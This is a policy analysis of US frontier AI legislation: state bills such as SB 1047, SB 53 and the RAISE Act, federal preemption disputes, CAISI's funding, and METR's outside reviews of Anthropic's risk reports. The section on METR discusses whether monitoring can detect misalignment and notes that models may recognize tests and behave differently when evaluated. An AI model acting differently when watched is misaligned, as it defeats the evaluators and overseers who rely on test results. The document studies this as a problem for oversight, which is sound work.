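California offers the clearest comparison because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote a strict bill, SB 1047, and later a milder one, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

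| In SB 1047 | In SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | Dropped |
| No release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Dropped |
| Outside audit every year | Developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Operators of computing clusters must check who their customers are | Dropped |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
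| Fines of up to 10 percent of a model's training compute cost for a first violation | Up to $1 million |
| Whistleblower protections | Kept |

For a model that cost $200 million to train, the maximum fine for a first violation therefore fell from $20 million to $1 million. Wiener did make some additions, and CSIS notes that SB 53 was the first of these bills to list loss of control among the risks it covered.

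When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only the largest models, and its main duties fall only on large companies. An early version would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that requirement. Newsom's objection therefore applied at least as strongly to SB 53, so the bill's lighter duties are a more plausible explanation for why he signed it.

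By then he also had political cover from a report he had commissioned after the veto, in which academics and other experts recommended greater transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. SB 53 followed most of this advice but did not require outside evaluation.

Anthropic's position also shifted. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. It then endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not endorse SB 53 before it passed, but by June 2026 it was treating SB 53 as part of the starting point for a national law.

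### How New York cut back the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to weaken it. New York governors often sign the original bill in exchange for agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment, which the legislature passes early the next year.

The bill that passed in June would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. The maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A test based on company revenue replaced one based on the cost of training.

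The law also lost its rules for distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of larger ones. CSIS reports that early versions of the bill also protected whistleblowers and required outside audits. The audit requirement met fierce opposition, and neither provision is in the law.

Some of the changes made the act stricter. They lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, added loss of control to the list of risks, and gave developers only 24 hours to report an imminent danger. Hochul and the legislature also added the rule-writing office.

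The legislatures of California and New York, both heavily Democratic states, voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but in both cases the governor kept the ban out of law. A federal bill could also fail after winning majorities in both chambers, because Trump could veto it.

### Do strict bills fail because they are strict?

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments through June 2026. Six were state bills: SB 1047, the three state laws, and bills then pending in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments 20 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and an earlier Anthropic proposal for transparency rules.

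All nine would require developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models and publish a safety framework. Stricter requirements, such as the ability to shut a model down, had mostly disappeared. CSIS concluded that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. It suggested that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards its text.

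The evidence is weaker than nine cases might suggest. Three of the six state bills became law, Newsom vetoed one, and two were unfinished. Only one complete bill had clearly failed, so most of the evidence consists of provisions that legislators removed from bills that passed. If New York copied California, their laws also aren't independent tests of what a legislature will accept.

Illinois is a partial exception because it kept the outside audit that California and New York gave up. Its governor signed the law three months after the restricted release of Mythos, whereas the other two states had settled their main terms before anyone knew what Mythos could do. One law isn't enough to show that Mythos made the difference, but it does show that a provision can fail in two states and pass in a third within a year.

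Legislators may also put strict provisions in a bill so they can concede them later. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025, but the final text two months later omitted it. If its supporters expected to lose it, its removal is little evidence of whether they could have passed it by fighting harder. The shutdown requirement in SB 1047 is better evidence of a limit on what could become law, because Wiener kept it in the version sent to Newsom.

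That limit may have changed. CSIS found that shutdown provisions had lost support, but its study ended in June. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act revived the idea in July, though neither has passed.

European law is another reason to doubt that strictness alone explains why proposals failed. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 FLOPs, the threshold Anthropic proposed in June. Epoch AI, a research group cited by CSIS, estimated that three models were above 10^26 FLOPs in May 2026 and about 15 more were above 10^25. A 10^25 threshold would therefore have covered about six times as many models as a 10^26 threshold, though the count is rough because many developers don't publish their training compute. But Europe did not go further than American proposals on everything. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters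 of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

The pattern CSIS found also depends on company practices, which change. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many competitors already followed. It has since started giving access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. If other developers do the same, embedding outside evaluators could be the next voluntary practice to become law. There is no voluntary version of an outsider's power to stop training, because a developer that grants that power gives up control.

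### The drug law of 1938

A disaster can close a wide gap much faster than these cases suggest. Before 1938, American drug companies didn't have to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The government could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol.

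A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, within nine months of the first deaths.

Even then, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the government objected, much as OpenAI's plan would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress did not require officials to approve each drug before sale until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

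The July 2026 break-ins have not had a comparable effect. They killed nobody, and the harm was much harder for the public to see than the poisoning of a child. The Food and Drug Administration also had inspectors in 1937, who traced most of the unsold elixir across the country, whereas CAISI depends on developers' cooperation.

People remember the elixir partly because a law followed, and they are less likely to remember disasters after which Congress did nothing. The case therefore shows that Congress can close a wide gap in less than a year, but not how often it does so.

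The drug bill that had failed to pass since 1933 proved useful after the deaths in 1937, because Congress already had a text to strengthen. The FRONTIER Act could serve the same purpose after an AI disaster. Unlike the drug bill before 1937, it already includes a power to keep a dangerous product off the market.

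## Why does the dispute over state laws hold up a federal one?

Obernolte and Trahan wrote a frontier safety bill together in July 2026, but by November Trahan was prepared to go on without him. Her plan to let states keep stricter laws was the change most likely to divide them. The same disagreement had already defeated two Republican attempts to limit state AI laws.

### What each side would give up

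Technology companies and many Republicans want one national rule in place of state laws. Many Democrats, some Republicans and many state legislators would give up state powers only in return for strong federal protection, and some would not give them up at all. In principle, the two sides could agree that companies accept federal safety duties and states give up the power to add to them.

Each side can block the federal law the other prefers. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so the 53 Republicans in the outgoing Congress could not override state law without Democratic help. Democrats could not pass a strict bill that left state laws in place, because Republican leaders decided what reached the House floor. From January, Democrats will control the agenda in both chambers, but Republicans will have 44 senators, three more than they need to block a bill, and Trump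 can veto whatever passes.

Both sides can also accept the failure of a federal bill. If none passes, Democrats keep the laws of California, New York and Illinois and can try to strengthen them, while companies avoid federal fines and emergency orders.

The industry mainly argues that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

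Very few of those 131 laws concern frontier safety. Only three states have frontier laws, and all three use the same compute threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest rule on each point. Online safety laws are a better example of a real conflict. Keith reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that some of these laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. A federal law that displaced only state frontier rules would not fix that. The patchwork argument therefore supports the broad preemption that Democrats reject more strongly than the narrow kind they might accept.

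Republican states could also lose laws. Texas prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide, and a law professor told the Associated Press that a federal law like the one the White House proposes could override parts of the Texas code (*White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill that used the familiar 10^26 threshold and required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican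 primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but defying the White House on AI did not stop him from winning.

### Two defeats in Congress

Senator Ted Cruz led the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. Such bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Democrats could not have stopped it alone. By the time of the vote, the provision would have withheld federal money from states that enforced AI rules, as Butler (2025) explains in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove it.

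That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and in September he said the idea was "not at all dead". Blackburn's later conduct suggests that she objected to the moratorium's terms rather than to preemption itself. FedScoop reports in *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* that in March 2026 she proposed a draft that would write Trump's order against state AI laws into statute. Her draft added protections for children and artists, whereas the moratorium would have replaced state laws with almost nothing.

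Republicans next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill for fiscal 2026, which Congress could hardly refuse to pass. This also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In the spring, House Republican leaders considered attaching it to a package of bills on children's online safety, as PYMNTS reports in *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

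The White House's legislative recommendations of 20 March 2026 followed the same approach. They said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to punish developers when someone else uses their product to break the law (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In return, the administration offered measures on child safety and electricity prices. Neil Chilson, a Republican former official at the Federal Trade Commission, saw this as an attempt "to build a larger tent". But the White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). A Democrat who cared mainly about frontier safety would have given up state law without getting a federal regulator.

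### What became of the December order

On 11 December 2025, after the second defeat, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program that states can spend on things other than building networks. The order also gave tasks to the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission.

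An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, because the Constitution gives that power to federal statutes and to rules based on them. Trump could only threaten to sue states and withhold money from them, and both threats were open to challenge. Colorado's attorney general said he might sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

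The Justice Department formed its task force in January 2026. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Commerce's list and the work of both commissions had stalled by May. The FTC proposed its policy statement in July. In late November, it was still unclear whether the task force or the FTC's legal theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

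Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which aimed to prevent discrimination by automated systems, is the only large state law to have fallen. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reports. The lawsuits may only have hastened the change, since Polis had expressed reservations about the original when he signed it.

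The order had little visible effect on frontier safety laws outside Utah. New York completed its law in March and Illinois enacted a stricter one in July, while the threats were in force.

### Four forms of preemption

Congress can override state law in several ways, and a single bill can combine them. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding to the federal rule on a subject, or a floor, which lets them go further. It can also divide regulation by activity, taking over the rules on how companies build a model and leaving states to regulate how people use it. A time limit returns the power to the states after a set period unless Congress acts again.

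These forms would have very different effects on SB 53 and another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

| Form | Example | SB 53 | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Main duties fall; whistleblower protections probably survive | Probably survives, because it does not concern catastrophic risk |
| Floor | Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Stricter parts survive | Survives |
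| Development but not use | House draft, June 2026 | Falls; similar federal duties replace it | Falls; no federal duty replaces it |
| Time limit | Three-year clause in the same draft | Enforceable again when the clause expires | Enforceable again when the clause expires |

The potential loss of AB 2013 explains much of the hostility to the June draft. Supporters could describe the loss of SB 53 as a trade, since the draft contained federal versions of its duties. For training data, however, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists only a pilot program to create a template for documenting models and their data. California would have lost AB 2013's legal requirement without a federal requirement to replace it.

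The July bill is also ambiguous. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects it covers. A court might decide that SB 53 is not "new" because it has been in force since January 2026. The sponsors probably did mean to override SB 53, since *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names it as a target. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the affected state laws in the bill.

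Both versions would preserve laws that apply to every kind of business. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so it could probably have continued under either version.

### How the three-year clause went down

The June draft met immediate opposition, centered on its three-year ban on state laws about model development. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, called any attempt to restrict states unacceptable. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the clause a "generational mistake" that turned a minimum standard into a maximum. ARI had started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before she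 released the text, so part of the opposition did not depend on the wording.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but did not think it justified overriding state laws. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Ted Lieu's rejection of the draft was especially damaging because he had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

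Two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. A third, NetChoice, liked much of it but objected to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime", Roll Call reports. NetChoice wanted to weaken the auditing requirements, which were meant as a concession to unions and safety groups, while those groups were attacking the draft's concessions to industry.

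Even the draft's effect on the state frontier laws was unclear. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft would not override them, but Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them.

### A good framework with a harmful clause

Charlie Bullock argued against the clause, although he considered the rest of the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed. He thought the Commerce Department could write detailed rules for auditors, which Illinois lacks the staff and expertise to do, and that the federal government would start building skills it may need urgently. But he concluded that the draft would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

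Bullock's objection begins with the draft's definition of "development". *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026) notes that the term covers everything a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", which includes deciding that the model is safe enough to release. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" development, a phrase no earlier preemption statute uses. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as what it is called.

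He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the court held that the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses.

The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. Such a law regulates a product in use, but if a company can realistically obey it only by retraining the model, a court might treat it as a rule about development. Bullock was unsure whether the draft would override such laws, but he was nearly certain that it would override parts of the Texas code, Colorado's replacement law and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

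He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. As models become more dangerous, he expects states to pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. The clause would have blocked many of them, and Congress might not have replaced its first attempt with anything stronger.

If states cannot run a complicated audit program, the state laws that the clause would prevent may not be worth much. But a state can ban a product feature without audits, and even a badly enforced state law gives companies a reason to support a better federal one. Bullock's conclusion is most convincing for child safety, where the draft would have taken away state powers without offering federal protection.

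He also thought Congress could easily fix the problem by replacing state rules on catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects and leaving all other state rules alone. He predicted that most AI safety advocates would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

### The sponsors' answer

Trahan presented the draft as a starting point for negotiation. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she told Hendrix. She thinks a single national standard makes sense for the model itself, meaning its weights and architecture, but that states should control how AI is used in housing, hiring, health care and credit. She pointed to clauses protecting privacy, civil rights and consumer law, and to one that preserved state rules on the design of AI systems already released. That last clause would have helped a state defend its chatbot law,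 though a court could still have asked whether the law really governed training.

She defended the time limit as a way to force Congress to return to the subject. If the draft had become law in December 2026, preemption would have ended in December 2029. She cited Section 230 as a warning, because Congress has never had to renew that 1996 law, which protects websites from liability for what users post. With an expiry date, inaction by Congress returns power to the states instead of favoring the companies.

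The three-year limit on blocking state laws addresses the fear of a permanent freeze, but not the fear of losing three important years. CAISI's authority under the draft would also have ended after three years, according to Roll Call. If Congress had not acted by then, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal audit program lost the office that ran it.

Republican sponsors emphasized uniformity. Erin Houchin of Indiana argued that a patchwork of state laws would make the United States fall behind China.

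In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause to risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, close to the exchange Bullock had suggested. His prediction was partly right. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had criticized the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower preemption. CCIA was not among the nine organizations whose praise Trahan's office published.

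Carson welcomed some of the changes but still opposed the clause. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he pointed out that preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed evaluators would take years to develop. The sponsors had also dropped the time limit. He feared courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

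His point about timing needs a qualification, because licensed evaluators would judge whether a developer's safety practices are good enough, which no state now requires. If the evaluators arrived late, the harm would come from having stopped a state that wanted to require such judgments sooner, not from removing an existing protection.

### Would a floor break the deadlock?

The floor in Trahan's November outline addresses the main objection of the unions, safety groups and state legislators, and it would let states respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress.

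Someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. Deadlines for incident reports are easy to compare, since the July bill's 72 hours is stricter than California's 15 days. But if a state made developers publish exactly how testers had defeated a model's safeguards, the state would call its law more protective because it informed the public, and a developer would object that it also helped criminals. Unless the statute included a clear test, judges would have to settle such disputes case by case.

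A federal floor, which states may exceed, offers companies much less than a ceiling does, though the difference could be small at first. If Congress matched the strictest state rule on every subject, no state would have a stricter one to enforce when the law took effect. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to build on the strongest state protections in this way. Uniformity would end once a state passed a stricter law, and companies would then have federal duties and a growing set of state ones. That might happen quickly. In November, Democrats raised their number of governorships to 30 and won full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

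For the same reason, the floor probably reduces Trahan's Republican support. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. He accepted audits and emergency orders in return for preemption. Anthropic gave a similar reason for including preemption in its October draft, saying some members of Congress would not pass an AI law without it.

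Preemption had not brought in many Republican votes. The July bill had three Republican sponsors, and the party's leaders had not brought it up for a vote by early December. The White House wanted to preempt state laws without imposing the bill's federal duties. A federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, also appeals to Republicans who want to protect their own states' laws, such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who helped write the SAFE AI outline. In the Senate, Josh Hawley already sponsors a federal testing bill with no preemption.

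The floor therefore shifts the deadlock to the Senate and the White House rather than ending it. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House, 41 more than a majority, so they could pass Trahan's version there without Republican votes. In the Senate, if they stayed united, they would need four Republicans to end debate, and Hawley is the only one with an obvious reason to join them. The bill would then need the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws.

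A narrower limit on state laws might attract more Republicans and still be acceptable to some critics of the June draft. It could cover only catastrophic risk, take effect once the federal rules were working, and expire after a few years. These restrictions would answer each of Carson's July objections to the preemption clause. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud. Schruers said at the same event that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal.

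Delay makes such a deal harder, because states keep passing laws that their residents and legislators then want to protect. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, made this point in May in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The election has also weakened Trahan's reason to accept a ceiling. That reason was strong in July, when she could not get a House vote without Republican leaders. From January she will need Republicans only in the Senate and the White House, and she can pass a floor through the House before offering them anything.

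## Could agencies and courts carry out the proposed rules?

Some of the gap would remain even if Congress had the votes to pass the proposals. The federal office that tests frontier models runs on about $15 million a year. Outside evaluators can sometimes show that a model is dangerous, but they can't yet show that one is safe. Courts also haven't settled how far the government may go to stop a company from publishing a model.

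### CAISI's money, staff and influence

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The rest of CAISI's $15 million budget comes from a federal technology loan spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 experts if CAISI bought no computing time. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

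| Body or proposal | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs | $84 million |
| House draft of June 2026 | $100 million |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | About $7 billion |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | More than $20 billion |

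The FAA and FDA, in the last two rows, are far larger than CAISI, but they are a poor guide to what it needs. Most of the FAA's money pays for air traffic control, and the part that certifies aircraft and inspects airlines spends a little under $2 billion. The FDA regulates food and medical devices as well as drugs. Both agencies oversee thousands of companies, while CAISI would deal mainly with about five. A budget of $100 million a year would give it $20 million per company, compared with $3 million now.

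Even $100 million a year might not be enough to run a mandatory system. IFP's estimate covers the work that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI, such as building tests, running them and sharing the results. It doesn't cover licensing evaluators, checking developers' risk reports or defending an emergency order in court. MeriTalk reports that the House draft would have left about $16 million a year for all of that, and only through fiscal 2029.

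More funding for CAISI has bipartisan support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the office would benefit from more resources, and Obernolte said it probably needed close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the conservative America First Policy Institute also asks Congress to increase CAISI's funding. But when members of the House Science Committee tried to add money in June, a procedural rule limited them to the appropriators' ceiling of $20 million. Transformer quotes Charlie Bullock as saying that amount would let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

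Congress could avoid that ceiling by charging developers. Drug and device companies already pay nearly half of the FDA's budget in fees. If five developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $20 million, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

CAISI's testing record is hard to judge from outside. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reported instruction (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The difference may reflect secrecy as much as skill, since CAISI employs some of the most respected technical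 staff in Washington.

CAISI's lack of influence is easier to show. It seems to have tested Fable days before the June shutdown, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over. In April the White House had removed the office's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. A larger budget wouldn't prevent either problem, but a statute might if it defined CAISI's duties and required other officials to consider its findings.

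### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

The nonprofit METR has publicly examined Anthropic's safety claims more closely than any other outside group, so its work gives a good idea of what a mandatory evaluation could deliver. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the new estimate by claiming, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

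Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

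METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the models are safe mostly because their abilities are limited, there is less reason for reassurance as models become more capable.

The review was also fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that the company has since promised evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's June framework would have Congress take that power away from developers by generally leaving evaluators free to publish anything that isn't confidential.

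METR got much more access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff analyzed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI caused much of the speedup. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

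METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it. Deeper access made METR's finding more useful, but the public has to take it largely on trust. A regulator with the unredacted version could check the finding, which is a practical argument for sending that version to the government.

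Outside reviewers are already good at finding weak arguments. In a review of Anthropic's previous report, METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing response as a negative answer. METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since.

Evaluators can also prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, by getting it to do it. Proving that a model won't misbehave is much harder. If a model misbehaves at random with probability p on each task, the chance that n tests all come back clean is:

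(1 − p)^n

A model that misbehaves in one of every 1,000 cases has about a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. So 3,000 clean tests rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly one in 1,000. A model that performed a million tasks a day could still misbehave a thousand times daily. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic says one limit of its risk report is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a later research post in which the company warned that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended.

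For the foreseeable future, therefore, honest evaluators will often conclude that a model's risk is probably low but that nobody can be sure. Whether the model can be sold will then depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the government does, so an uncertain result would usually leave the model on sale. If the developer had to prove that its safeguards were adequate, as Amodei's fifth principle suggests, the same result could keep the model off the market.

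### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it model access and computing credits. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this isn't enough to make METR independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

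A statute could easily fix the last problem by making access compulsory, but not the shortage of people, which would take longer. The METR team working inside Anthropic has six members, and Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate.

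The same shortage would affect the licensing of evaluators under the FRONTIER Act. Commerce would need staff who can recognize a weak evaluation in order to refuse a license to a weak evaluator, and it would have to hire them from the small group of people who could be doing evaluations. Anthropic has suggested cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers. These would reduce conflicts of interest but make the shortage worse, because much of the relevant experience exists only inside the companies. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, for example, used to work at OpenAI.

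A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what changes when companies no longer choose and pay their own auditors. Factories there normally chose and paid their pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

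Random assignment stops a developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and pooled funding stops any single developer from threatening an evaluator's income. Neither would do much about the social ties that Gyges describes if all the qualified evaluators belonged to the same circle. An industry-run fund could also make evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole. AI regulators would also struggle to copy the repeat measurements that gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to be accurate, because nobody can remeasure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe the way a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney. Anthropic's idea of rating evaluators on the rigor of their published reasoning is a partial substitute.

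ARI wants the government to do the evaluations itself at first, since no private market for them exists, and then gradually hand them over to approved private bodies. This avoids the payment problem but puts even more work on CAISI, or whichever agency gets the job.

### How much power could Congress give an agency?

The Constitution lets Congress delegate broad decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one in only one year, 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a loosely worded telecommunications program against the same challenge. A power to block models that present an "unacceptable risk" would invite a challenge if the statute left that term undefined, but it would probably survive if the statute tied the term to deaths, dollar losses and a list of causes, as the FRONTIER Act does.

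Hassabis's standards body would face a stricter test because it would be private. Courts generally allow private organizations to help regulate only under an agency's supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the body on which he modeled his proposal, from expelling a brokerage before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a product off the American market on its own authority would probably face the same objection. Congress could address it by letting a federal agency review each refusal before it took effect, though this would slow decisions somewhat.

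Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. They usually did until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A judge would therefore decide independently what "imminent" means. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, so drafters who want the secretary of commerce's definition to count should include that authorization in the bill.

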